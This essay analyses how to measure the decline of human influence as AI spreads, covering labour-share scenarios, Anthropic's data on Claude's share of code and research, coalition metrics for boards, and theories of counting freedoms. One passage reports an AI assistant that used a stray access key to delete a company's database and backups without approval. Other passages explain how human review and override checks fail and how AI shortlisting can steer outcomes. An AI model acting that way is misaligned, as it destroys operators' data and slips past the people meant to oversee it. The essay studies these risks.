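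AI's share of tasks is the share of the economy's work that AI affects, multiplied by the share of that work people actually do with AI or hand over to it. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the first at 14%, based on the kinds of work for which people use Claude. They put the second at 10%, lower than the 18% of US firms that were using AI in late 2025 according to Census data, because those firms use it for only some of their work. The product is 1.4% of the economy's work, weighted by pre-AI wages. This estimate is rough and probably low, since it counts assistance at half weight and ignores tasks for which people seldom use Claude. Converting AI capacity into human-equivalent workers gives a higher figure, about 3% for late 2025, but that includes work that AI could do but nobody requested.

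The scenarios start from this point and diverge mostly after 2027:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
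| Total labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which is 30% of all work. The scenarios also differ in how much AI saves on each task and in how many new tasks appear for people. In the modest scenario, one new human task appears for every two that AI takes over, while in the extreme scenario none appear. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed US adults and ran their expectations through the model. The median result was a labour share of 57.2%, near that of the substantial scenario.

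Labour's share falls because workers lose the whole wage for an automated task, even when the saving is small. If a machine does a $50 job for $49, workers lose $50 and the machine's owner gains $49, although the economy is only $1 better off. A large saving hurts labour less. If the machine does the job for $2, the owner receives only $2, and customers have $48 left to spend on other things, including work that people still do. The model assumes that tasks complement one another, so the work that AI can't do takes a growing part of total spending.

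In the extreme scenario, AI does 27% of the work without a person, and by the model's equations those tasks earn about 12% of national income. Capital's share rises by more than that, by 15 points to 55%. The other three points go to the owners of all other capital, such as buildings and machinery, because that capital becomes scarcer and earns a higher return.

Capital also receives a large share of income without any AI. It gets 40% and labour gets 60%, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is already 67%. In the extreme scenario, it would be 121%. If this ratio were used as a proxy for AI-to-human influence, it would exceed a 50% threshold for intervention even without any AI.

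Forces other than AI also move the labour share. Korinek and colleagues note that the four-point fall in their substantial scenario is only slightly smaller than the fall in the US labour share over the four decades after 1980, most of which came before modern AI. In their model, the amount of AI work in the extreme scenario can leave the labour share anywhere between 41% and 49%, depending on how quickly investors can add capital. The average wage is 9% lower than it would have been without AI if new capital is very slow to arrive, and 30% higher if capital is available without limit at an unchanged return.

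In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. This is close to pure relative disempowerment for workers as a group, because their combined income buys a much smaller share of what the economy produces. Cognitive workers also lose in absolute terms. Their combined wages are 31% lower than they would have been without AI, while workers in other occupations gain nearly as much in total as cognitive workers lose.

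The model stops in 2030 partly because it leaves out advances in robotics. It also leaves out politics. Restrepo (2025) considers a later economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share of GDP then tends towards zero, and wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same job. People could still earn something, but their pay would no longer depend on how scarce human skill was.

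### What current data show about AI's share of work

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures about its own work, and they differ widely depending on what it counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of code contributions, according to an Anthropic securities filing that the news site Infobae covered in October. Each engineer was then contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

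The figure for research is much lower. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's own models rated who had led what, so a bias in how a model judges its own contribution would distort the estimate. Such a bias probably can't explain the whole rise, but the 26% figure is less reliable than a count of lines of code. Outside raters could check it by rating a sample of the same projects.

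Neither share brings a similar gain in speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says that Anthropic, in its August risk report, judged that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A typical project therefore still took more than half as long as it would have without AI, even though Claude wrote most of the code. Presumably much of the remaining time was spent choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to finish and deciding whether to trust the results.

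Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the user knew the subject well. A user's expertise can therefore raise AI's share of the tasks while the user remains in charge, so the code figure is a poor guide to who directs the work.

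Some alternative measures don't depend on a model's judgement of its own role. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking, among other things, capital's share of spending on AI research and how researchers divide their time. If researchers spent most of the week reviewing output and hardly any time setting directions, that would be better evidence of lost influence than a further rise of a few percentage points in the share of code written by AI.

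AI companies are among the heaviest users of AI, so their figures are a poor guide to the rest of the economy. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. That figure doesn't measure how much work they delegate to AI, so it doesn't mean that AI does a fifth of the work.

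Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the scenarios, saw no significant impact on the US labour market. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. An AI share of 1% or 2% might well be too small to appear in unemployment data, and AI that helps people keep up with growing demand would not raise unemployment whatever its share. Korinek and colleagues think the figures so far fit both a technology with a small economic effect and the early stage of one with a very large effect.

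### Does it matter that people own the AI?

One objection to all these measures is that AI systems don't earn anything. The $250 billion of AI GDP went to chip owners, cloud companies and AI developers, and through them to shareholders, lenders and tax offices. A farmer who buys a tractor doesn't lose influence to it, even if it does nine-tenths of the ploughing. On this view, "AI share of GDP" is a misleading name for the income of one group of people, and a rising share shows only that those people are getting richer.

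The objection is correct about where the money goes, so we can't treat AI's income as money AI could spend as it liked. A total for humanity can also hide large losses for some people, as it would for cognitive workers in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of US Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up for those losses. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

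The usual reply, which draws on the gradual disempowerment argument, is that wages give people bargaining power that dividends don't. Workers can stop production by striking, but when shareholders sell, their claim passes to someone else and the machines keep running. Owners also rely on governments to honour their claims, and governments would need most people less if AI companies replaced them as the main source of tax. That would be a large change for advanced economies, where income and payroll taxes are the backbone of revenue, according to Korinek and McKelvey.

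Firms would still need customers, though it wouldn't matter to them whether those customers lived on wages or dividends. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, but they argue that AI operations could become a growing part of demand, with companies building data centres and supplying one another, until household spending mattered much less. AI investment has doubled quickly, but at 1.4% of GDP it is still a long way from that.

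The strength of the reply depends on who owns the capital and how secure their claims are. Governments could tax capital more heavily or own some of it on the public's behalf. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) analyses both options, among others. A fund that paid every citizen a dividend would spread the income from AI widely, and voters who lived on the dividend would have a strong reason to defend the fund.

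Ownership also doesn't establish who directs the money. A retired teacher may own part of a pension fund whose software chooses the investments, votes the shares and replaces managers who perform badly. The income and legal title are the teacher's, but the teacher may not know what the fund owns. The fund's accounts would look the same whether its trustees checked the software's decisions or approved them all without reading them.

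## Measuring who decides when AI joins or replaces human decision-makers

The rules for making a decision are a better guide to who makes it than income or legal title. A pension fund's trustees, a bank's credit committee and a city council each follow a rule that determines which groups of members can get their way. Moon and Boudreaux use these groups to measure human influence without counting money or chips. Their model, which RAND published in April 2026, tracks how these groups change as AI systems take on decision-making roles.

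The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. A problem in this theory has a set of members, a set of alternatives, and a rule that gives an outcome for every combination of preferences. Majority voting is one rule, and letting the oldest member decide is another. Moon and Boudreaux add AI systems to the set of members. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) instead treats an AI system's behaviour as the outcome of a collective choice and looks for good rules people could use to control the system together.

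### Decisive coalitions

In social choice theory, a coalition is any group of members, and it is decisive if the whole body must choose one alternative over another whenever everyone in the coalition prefers it, regardless of what the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. On a five-seat board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because if one left, the other three would still be decisive.

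Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. Comparing the majority board with a board whose chair decides everything shows what the first two add. Five members can form 32 coalitions, including the empty one. On the majority board, 16 are decisive (ten with three members, five with four, and one with all five). On the chair's board, the 16 coalitions that include the chair are decisive.

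Counting decisive coalitions therefore doesn't distinguish the two boards, but comparing who belongs to them does. Under majority rule, each member belongs to 11 of the 16 decisive coalitions. On the other board, the chair belongs to all 16, and each of the other members belongs to eight, exactly half, because their presence doesn't affect whether a coalition is decisive. The minimal decisive coalitions also shrink from three members to one.

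Composition describes whether a minimal coalition is made up of people, AI systems or both. The table shows how the composition of the ten minimal majorities changes as AI systems take over seats on the five-seat board.

| AI seats | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

AI systems need at least one person's support to pass anything when they hold two of the five seats, but not when they hold three. The third seat raises AI's share by 20 points, as every other added seat does, but it also removes people's guaranteed part in the decision. People's position starts to weaken before that. With one AI seat, any three of the four people can form a majority without the AI, but with two AI seats, all three people have to agree.

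An average would conceal this because, on this board, AI's average share of a minimal coalition always equals its share of the seats, so it moves smoothly from 40% to 60%. Counting the coalitions with no humans and those with no AI is more informative. The number with no humans is directly relevant to the minimum human presence that Moon and Boudreaux recommend for decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields.

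The critical number of seats also depends on the voting rule. If the five-member board needed four votes to pass a proposal, AI systems would need four seats to pass one alone. But they could block any proposal with two seats, a 40% share, because only three human votes would be left. Under simple majority rule, those three votes would be enough to pass it.

### Three ways for people to lose their say

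Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI reduces human agency, and their metrics register them differently.

Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in the decision. Suppose software prepares cases for a five-person credit committee so well that the bank cuts the committee to three. Every member is still human, so the composition has not changed. But approving a loan now takes two people instead of three, and the coalition-size metric shows this loss.

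AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power themselves, which can happen without anyone giving them a formal seat. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models people who can send an AI representative to take part in a collective decision for them. Most earlier research on AI in group decisions gave it a supporting role, such as guiding the discussion or drafting a note of what people agreed. If the busy members of a residents' association all sent AI representatives, the membership list would stay the same, and the composition metric would show a change only if someone recorded who had actually taken part.

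Agenda control is influence gained by choosing which alternatives reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three in the RAND interview, because people wouldn't know about the options that the AI had left out. An AI system with this role can have a great deal of influence without a vote. Suppose five people have to choose a site for a hospital, and they rank three possible sites as follows:

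| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | North | East | South |
| Two | East | South | North |
| One | South | North | East |

North beats East by three votes to two, East beats South by four to one, and South beats North by three to two. An AI system that shortlists two sites can therefore make any of the three win by pairing that site with the one it beats, even though the board is entirely human, everybody votes freely, and the count is correct.

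Agenda control is weaker when people's preferences are less evenly divided. If a majority preferred North to each of the other sites, the AI system could keep North from being chosen only by leaving it off the list, and any member who knew about North could ask why. The risk is greater when there are too many options for anyone to check, as with thousands of job applications or public comments. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that using AI to write US federal regulations could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. An official who chose among three AI-written drafts might be unable to explain why other options weren't offered.

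Coalition metrics can measure agenda control if the analyst treats shortlisting as a separate decision. The AI system alone decides the hospital board's shortlist, but an analyst who looked only at the final vote would record complete human control. The board could also estimate how much the shortlist matters by restoring a few rejected options at random and recording how often members choose one.

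### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They propose it as a reference point for judging how far a society still is from irreversibly losing its agency.

A human dictatorship would also satisfy this condition, since the dictator is a minimal coalition of one. So would a jury of twelve that must be unanimous to reach any verdict, because its only minimal coalition is the whole jury. Social choice theorists call such a group an oligarchy, because its members can impose anything they all want and each can block the rest. The condition alone therefore doesn't establish that power is concentrated, or that AI holds it.

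The other metrics supply the missing distinctions. Coalition size separates the dictator from the jury, and composition shows whether the dictator is a human or an AI. Composition also identifies intermediate cases. If the only minimal coalition consisted of one person and one AI system, neither could act without the other, which is far from both human control and human exclusion.

The mix of humans and AI in a deciding coalition probably also affects whether its control is permanent. A coalition that settles every choice also settles any proposal to change the rules, so nobody else can regain power by voting. Human dictatorships have still ended, because dictators die and depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them, which the formal rule doesn't account for. An AI system need not grow old, and it might not depend on anyone who could desert it. Boudreaux adds that people might no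 longer have the skills to take control back, and that removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complex. These are good reasons to expect a loss of human control to last, but they are predictions about institutions and don't follow from the mathematics.

### When copies of one model vote together

The count of minimal majorities treated every member as independent. This assumption is doubtful for AI systems because copies of the same model may hold two seats, and they are likely to judge the same papers in much the same way.

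A power index measures how often a voter's vote changes the result across all possible line-ups. The normalised Banzhaf index counts a swing each time a member's departure would make a winning coalition lose, and a member's power is their share of all swings. On a board of five independent members, each has six of the 30 swings, or 20% of the power. Two AI members would have 40% of the power, the same as their share of the seats.

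Now suppose the two AI members always vote the same way. They act as one member with two votes, alongside three people (X, Y and Z) with one vote each. A coalition needs three votes to win.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| AI pair, X | 3 | AI pair, X |
| AI pair, Y | 3 | AI pair, Y |
| AI pair, Z | 3 | AI pair, Z |
| AI pair, X, Y | 4 | AI pair |
| AI pair, X, Z | 4 | AI pair |
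| AI pair, Y, Z | 4 | AI pair |
| AI pair, X, Y, Z | 5 | None |
| X, Y, Z | 3 | X, Y, Z |

The pair has six of the 12 swings and each person has two, so the pair holds 50% of the power with 40% of the seats. The AI-to-human ratio is 67% when measured by seats but 100% when measured by power. The pair wins if even one person agrees with it, so all three people must vote together to defeat it.

People also lose power in absolute terms. If all the other members vote independently and at random, a person's vote changes the result 37.5% of the time. If the two AI members always vote the same way, this falls to 25%. More generally, if they agree a fraction q of the time, each person's vote is decisive with probability (2 − q)/4. Independent random voters agree half the time, which gives the original 37.5%, and copies that agree nine times out of ten would reduce it to 27.5%. Before appointing two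 AI members, an organisation could measure q by giving both the same past cases.

A third AI seat has a much larger effect. Three independent AI members would hold 60% of the power, but three that always voted together would hold all of it, and the two remaining people would never affect a result. A rule that capped AI's share of seats would therefore also need to limit how many AI members used the same model.

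The same problem could arise across many organisations at once. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a few companies and models are likely to dominate AI agents, at least at first. A few decision-makers could then, in effect, make decisions that millions of different people used to make. If a thousand banks each had one AI member on their credit committee, they would report an AI share of 20%, but if they all used the same model, its mistakes would push the decisions of a thousand committees in the same direction.

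Power indices also have a serious weakness: they assume every combination of votes is equally likely. Human votes are correlated too. If the three people on the board always voted together against the AI pair, they would have all the power and the pair none. The assumption becomes very misleading in large groups. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides would be under 2,000 votes about 95% of the time. A bloc of 2,000 AI votes, a fifth of one percent of the electorate, would decide about 95% of elections. Real voters share interests and parties, so the gap is usually far larger and a bloc of that size would rarely matter. Power indices are more useful for showing how a change in rules or membership shifts power on a small board than for estimating how often AI would win in practice.

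### Overrides, time and scope

A bloc can also form without any AI seats. If three of five human members always follow the advice of the same AI assistant, the assistant's recommendation wins every vote, even though the composition metric shows an entirely human board. Using the coalition model therefore also requires evidence about how people respond to AI advice.

Governments sometimes treat the presence of a human as if it settled who decides. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticises the US Department of Homeland Security for declining to classify AI tools as high-risk on the ground that a person reviews their output. Froude, a researcher at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, considers this defence a fallacy.

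Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give several reasons why a reviewer may have little influence. People who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They tend to accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, and they agree with an AI system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents often treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at it, because long use of AI weakens the skills that reviewers need. Their paper is a position paper that draws on many earlier studies, and some of the evidence on lost skills is preliminary.

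Boudreaux suggests tracking override rates, the time people have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. Overrides are the easiest of these to count, but a low override rate can mean either that the AI makes few errors or that the official misses many of them. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A careful official rejects 40 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects ten good ones, so the override rate is 5%. A new version then makes only ten errors in 1,000 recommendations. The same official catches eight of them and again rejects ten good recommendations, so the rate falls to 1.8%. The rate would also be 1.8% if a careless official using the old version caught only eight of its 50 errors and rejected ten good recommendations.

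One of the two officials catches 80% of errors and the other catches 16%. An organisation can measure this catch rate by inserting a few recommendations that it knows to be wrong. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictional weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. Another method is to have officials write down a provisional decision in a random sample of cases before they see the AI's advice. If they nearly always abandon their own view when the AI disagrees, the AI is effectively making the contested decisions, though it may be making them well. Boudreaux has a similar personal habit of laying out ideas before asking a model anything, out of worry about accepting whatever it offers.

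The time people have to review an AI's work means little unless we compare it with the time they need. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 40 minutes to read a 10,000-word record of an agent's work. A person with four minutes could read a tenth of it. If they were given five minutes but the record doubled in length, they could read only a sixteenth.

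Scope is harder to count. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026) describes AI progressing from tool to advisor, agent, and finally autonomous actor. An organisation could place each of its AI systems on this scale and track how many move up it. Official inventories generally use a simpler measure, such as the number of AI use cases. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US Congress's audit office, the Defense Department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February. The cases the auditors examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The total shows how widely the department uses AI, but it would stay at 378 if half the systems went from advising people to acting without them.

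An AI system's actual scope can also exceed the authority it was meant to have. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary by a critic of autonomous AI, describes an incident at PocketOS, a company that managed reservations for its customers. An AI assistant ran into a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's database and backups in nine seconds. Nobody had approved any of the steps. The company later recovered the data. A list of the assistant's assigned tasks would not have included deleting the database, so a measure of scope has to include what a system's access allows it to do.

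### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the largest study of how people defer to AI, but it covers private conversations rather than boards or offices. Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their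 position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could have one of these effects. A small model first filtered out conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That leaves room for error on a four-level scale, and the researchers caution against treating the rates as precise.

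The most common kind of severe case, severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example would be an assistant confirming a user's delusion. Even at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds of severe case were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

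The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and 5% of those on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Some conversations also contained signs that harm had occurred, such as users regretting that they had sent a message the AI wrote. Signs that users' beliefs had been distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that their actions had been distorted appeared in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chat to report regrets.

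In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the kind of person who leaves them may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. The data therefore don't firmly establish what caused the rise or whether it extends to all users.

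Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. This makes satisfaction a poor safeguard, at least in the short term. Ratings were much lower where people showed signs of having acted against their own values. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

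None of this measures who decides for society. The study looks at one conversation at a time, so a teenager asking how to answer a text message counts the same as a minister asking about a treaty proposal. Its definition also concerns what happens within a person's situation, not how much power the person has. Someone with accurate beliefs and authentic values could score perfectly without belonging to any decisive coalition.

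Researchers could combine coalition counts with conversation data by studying members of decision-making bodies. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that British MPs appear to use AI to help write speeches. For a measure of collective influence, it would matter far more whether AI also influences their votes, which a sample of anonymous consumer conversations can't show.

### Agency audits

RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. The audits would supplement developers' existing tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Moon and Boudreaux want such evaluations to detect when AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes, or shape which alternatives people see. They also recommend checking whether an organisation could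 restore human decision-making.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support human agency. This kind of benchmark is easier to run than an audit of institutions because it needs only the model and a set of prompts. But the same model could take minutes for one board, write the shortlist for another and vote on a third, with very different effects on who decides. An audit of the model alone would give all three boards the same result. To distinguish between them, auditors would need each board's voting rule, a record of which options the model had removed, and evidence of how often members disagreed with the model.

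## Counting the options open to AI systems and to people

The most literal proposal for an AI-to-human ratio counts the options themselves, without considering voting rules. In *Give Neo a Chance*, a writer who posted on AI safety forums in 2025 as "ank" proposes an "Agentic AI Doomsday Clock". It would total the freedoms and choices of AI agents and those of humans, and publish the comparison in real time. The writer warns of an irreversible dystopia once the AI total exceeds 50% of the human total and is growing faster. People would keep losing freedoms until they had none or, less probably, would never gain new ones.

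An earlier version of the clock set the alarm to go off when AI's sum exceeded ours, a ratio of 100% instead of 50%. The writer doesn't explain why the threshold later fell by half. The earlier version also made a narrower comparison, between the freedoms a language model has and those it would grant people.

The writer also gave no list of freedoms, no procedure for counting them and no data. In one comment, the writer guessed that AI agents might already have about 10% of the freedoms available to humanity. In another, the writer made what they called a wild guess that agents were 10% to 50% of the way to overtaking people. The top of that range is the level at which the later clock would sound. The writer published a short program that draws a branching tree of choices, but it uses random numbers rather than data about real people or AI systems.

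In March, the Swiss business school IMD (2026) moved its AI Safety Clock to 18 minutes before midnight. The clock tracks AI's sophistication, autonomy and execution, but doesn't compare AI's freedoms with people's.

The doomsday clock is only an idea so far. It is still worth examining, because counting options would measure influence more directly than counting chips or dollars. People can keep their income and their vote while losing the alternatives they care about. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can count freedoms.

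### Capabilities and freedoms

One reader replied that the earlier version might be confusing capabilities with freedom. Its examples of AI freedoms included holding almost everything humanity has written, copying oneself almost instantly and operating all over the world. People are unable to memorise the internet, even though no law stops them.

Whether an option such as memorising the internet belongs on the list depends on the definition of freedom. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), an interview, the political philosopher Ian Carter distinguishes freedom as not being prevented by other people from freedom as the ability to act, a view he associates with the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. People are as free as any AI system to memorise the internet under the first definition, but only the AI system is free to do so under the second.

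Ability is the better choice for a measure of influence, because an option that nobody can use doesn't change anything. Ability has to include access as well as skill, since an agent that writes excellent emails can't send one from a sealed test computer. The reader's objection is therefore a good reason to define the clock's terms, but it doesn't show that counting is impossible.

### How three axioms lead to counting

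Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, give the best-known argument for counting options. They wanted to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice each set offers, and they started from three axioms. Ways of getting to work illustrate all three:

- **Indifference:** someone who can only walk has as much freedom of choice as someone who can only take the train, because neither has a choice.
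- **Monotonicity:** someone who can either walk or take the train has more freedom than someone who can only walk.
- **Independence:** if two people gain the same new option, which neither had before, the comparison between them stays the same.

Together, these axioms allow only one ranking. By indifference, the walker and the train passenger are equally free. If each also gets a bicycle, they remain equally free by independence, so "walk or cycle" offers as much freedom as "train or cycle". Indifference also makes having only a bicycle equal to having only a bus, so by independence, adding the train to both makes "train or cycle" equal to "train or bus". Therefore "walk or cycle" equals "train or bus", although the two sets share no options.

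The same steps make any two sets of equal size equally free. By monotonicity, "walk or train" offers more freedom than "walk". It still does when both sets gain a bicycle, so three options offer more freedom than two, and the same reasoning extends to larger sets. Only the number of options matters, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive.

Even if we accept the axioms, they only rank sets of options, and the clock requires a percentage. Suppose an AI agent has 10 options and a person has 100. We could score freedom by the number of options, its square or its logarithm, and all three scores would rank every set in the same order. But the AI-to-human ratio would be 10% by number, 1% by square and 50% by logarithm. The axioms give no basis for choosing among these scores, so we can't use them to decide whether the alarm should sound. Measures of power in bits use the logarithm,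 but that choice needs a separate argument.

### Near-duplicates and bad options

The standard objection to counting is that it gives full weight to options that are almost the same. Suppose one traveller can take only the train and another can take only a red bus. If both gain the option of a blue bus, independence implies that they still have equal freedom. Most people would say that only the first has a real choice, because the second traveller's options differ only in colour.

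Pattanaik and Xu noticed this problem themselves and attributed it to the independence axiom, which ignores how similar the options are. The problem would be severe for the clock, because a chatbot that can word the same refusal in a thousand ways has a thousand options by simple counting.

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, suggests measuring how widely the options are spread. Each option is a point in a space whose dimensions are its measurable features, and a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the region that the existing ones enclose. This handles the buses well if colour isn't one of the features. But if buses leave at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and departure time is the only feature, a noon bus adds no freedom by this measure, even though it would help people who need to travel at midday. Klemisch-Ahlert therefore also considers ways of combining spread with number,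 though someone still has to choose the features.

Sen objects that the value of the options matters too. He thinks we should judge freedom by the valuable things a person can do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in social life. A choice among three terrible jobs doesn't seem to offer as much freedom as a choice among three good ones. Klemisch-Ahlert makes a similar point against the indifference axiom, comparing an option that guarantees food and basic liberties with one that means starvation and severe restrictions. Even when each is the only option available, it seems wrong to say they offer equal freedom.

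One way to improve on a simple count is to give each option a positive weight and add up the weights. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that, without further limits on the weights, this settles the order of two different sets only when one contains the other, in which case the larger set comes out ahead. If neither contains the other, the order depends on the weights chosen.

AI agents and people each have options the other lacks. For example, an agent can copy itself in minutes, while a person can vote, marry or eat. An analyst could therefore make either total larger by choosing the weights. The clock's inventor accepts that some freedoms are more important than others, so the clock would need weights, but the posts don't offer any. Economists who count tasks can weight them by the wages people used to earn for them, but most freedoms have never had a price.

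### Carter's defence of an overall measure

Carter argues that we should not give up on measuring total freedom and discuss only particular freedoms, even if the value of options matters a great deal. He argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning value that doesn't depend on the worth of the particular things one is free to do. For example, someone who doesn't yet know what they will want next year has a reason to care how much remains open to them. In Carter and Costella, he argues that a measure weighted by value captures how good our options are rather than how much freedom we have.

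Carter's alternative, in *A measure of freedom* (1999), is to identify actions by where and when they happen, and to treat constraints as a matter of which actions are physically possible together. For example, a person can't be both in the office and at the beach at noon, and can't walk through a door that someone else is holding shut.

The economist Robert Sugden objects that no measure of action is neutral, since choosing one reflects some view of what matters. Carter replies that we can have ethical reasons for choosing a measure that contains no ethical terms. An airline weighs luggage because it cares about fuel and safety, but the measured weight doesn't depend on those concerns. This seems a good answer, though it doesn't show that physical extent is the right thing to measure.

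Variety is harder for Carter's theory to account for, because the theory measures freedom without evaluating the options. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, a critique, starts from the widely shared judgement that a more diverse set of options offers more freedom. Diverse options seem to need significant differences between them, and which differences are significant depends on values. Carter maintains that his physical approach can account for diversity.

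Physical differences are a poor guide to what AI systems decide. Voting for one party instead of another moves a pencil a few centimetres, and approving a loan instead of refusing it may change a few characters in a database. A purely physical measure would treat the two options in each case as nearly identical unless it also counted their consequences, and then someone would have to decide which consequences to include. The philosopher Matthew Kramer proposes multiplying physical extent by factors for value. Carter rejects this because it makes the measure depend on the worth of specific options again. It would also bring back the problem of choosing weights for the clock.

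### One contract, counted four ways

All these methods assume we know where one action ends and the next begins. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm, works a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. He may have performed four actions, or one action with four descriptions. *Counting Actions* (1980), a doctoral dissertation, argues that the answer depends on the circumstances and that the concept of an action doesn't settle it in advance.

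AI agents make this a practical problem. Suppose a company signs ten supply contracts in a week. An AI agent handles one of them and negotiates all 60 clauses. Employees handle the other nine using a standard form, and negotiate only five clauses in each. Each of these nine contracts takes one person a day. The company's software logs 3,000 steps, such as searches and edits, for the agent's contract and 100 for each of the employees' contracts.

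| What counts as a choice | AI | People | AI-to-human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed contract | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| A negotiated clause | 60 | 45 | 133% |
| A logged step | 3,000 | 900 | 333% |
| A token written or thought | 200,000 | 2.2 million | 9% |

The last row assumes that the agent writes 200,000 tokens, and it uses Epoch AI's estimate that a person thinks roughly 240,000 tokens in a working day. The ratio for the same week's work can be far above or far below 50%.

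Finer descriptions don't always favour the AI, as the last row shows. In practice, though, the available data probably would favour it, because software records an agent's small steps automatically, while an employee who considers six suppliers over lunch leaves no record. A clock that relied on logs would overstate AI's share even if every entry were correct.

The table counts choices that someone made. Counting the options that were open gives even less stable results. If the agent can only sign or refuse, it has two options. If it can choose between two wordings for each of 60 clauses, it could produce 2^60 contracts, or about a billion billion. An employee with 50 such clauses could produce 2^50, about a thousandth as many, although the two jobs are much alike. A reader of *Share AI Safety Ideas* (ank, 2025) raised a related difficulty about simulating possible futures and wrote that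 the "branching tree explodes with possibilities".

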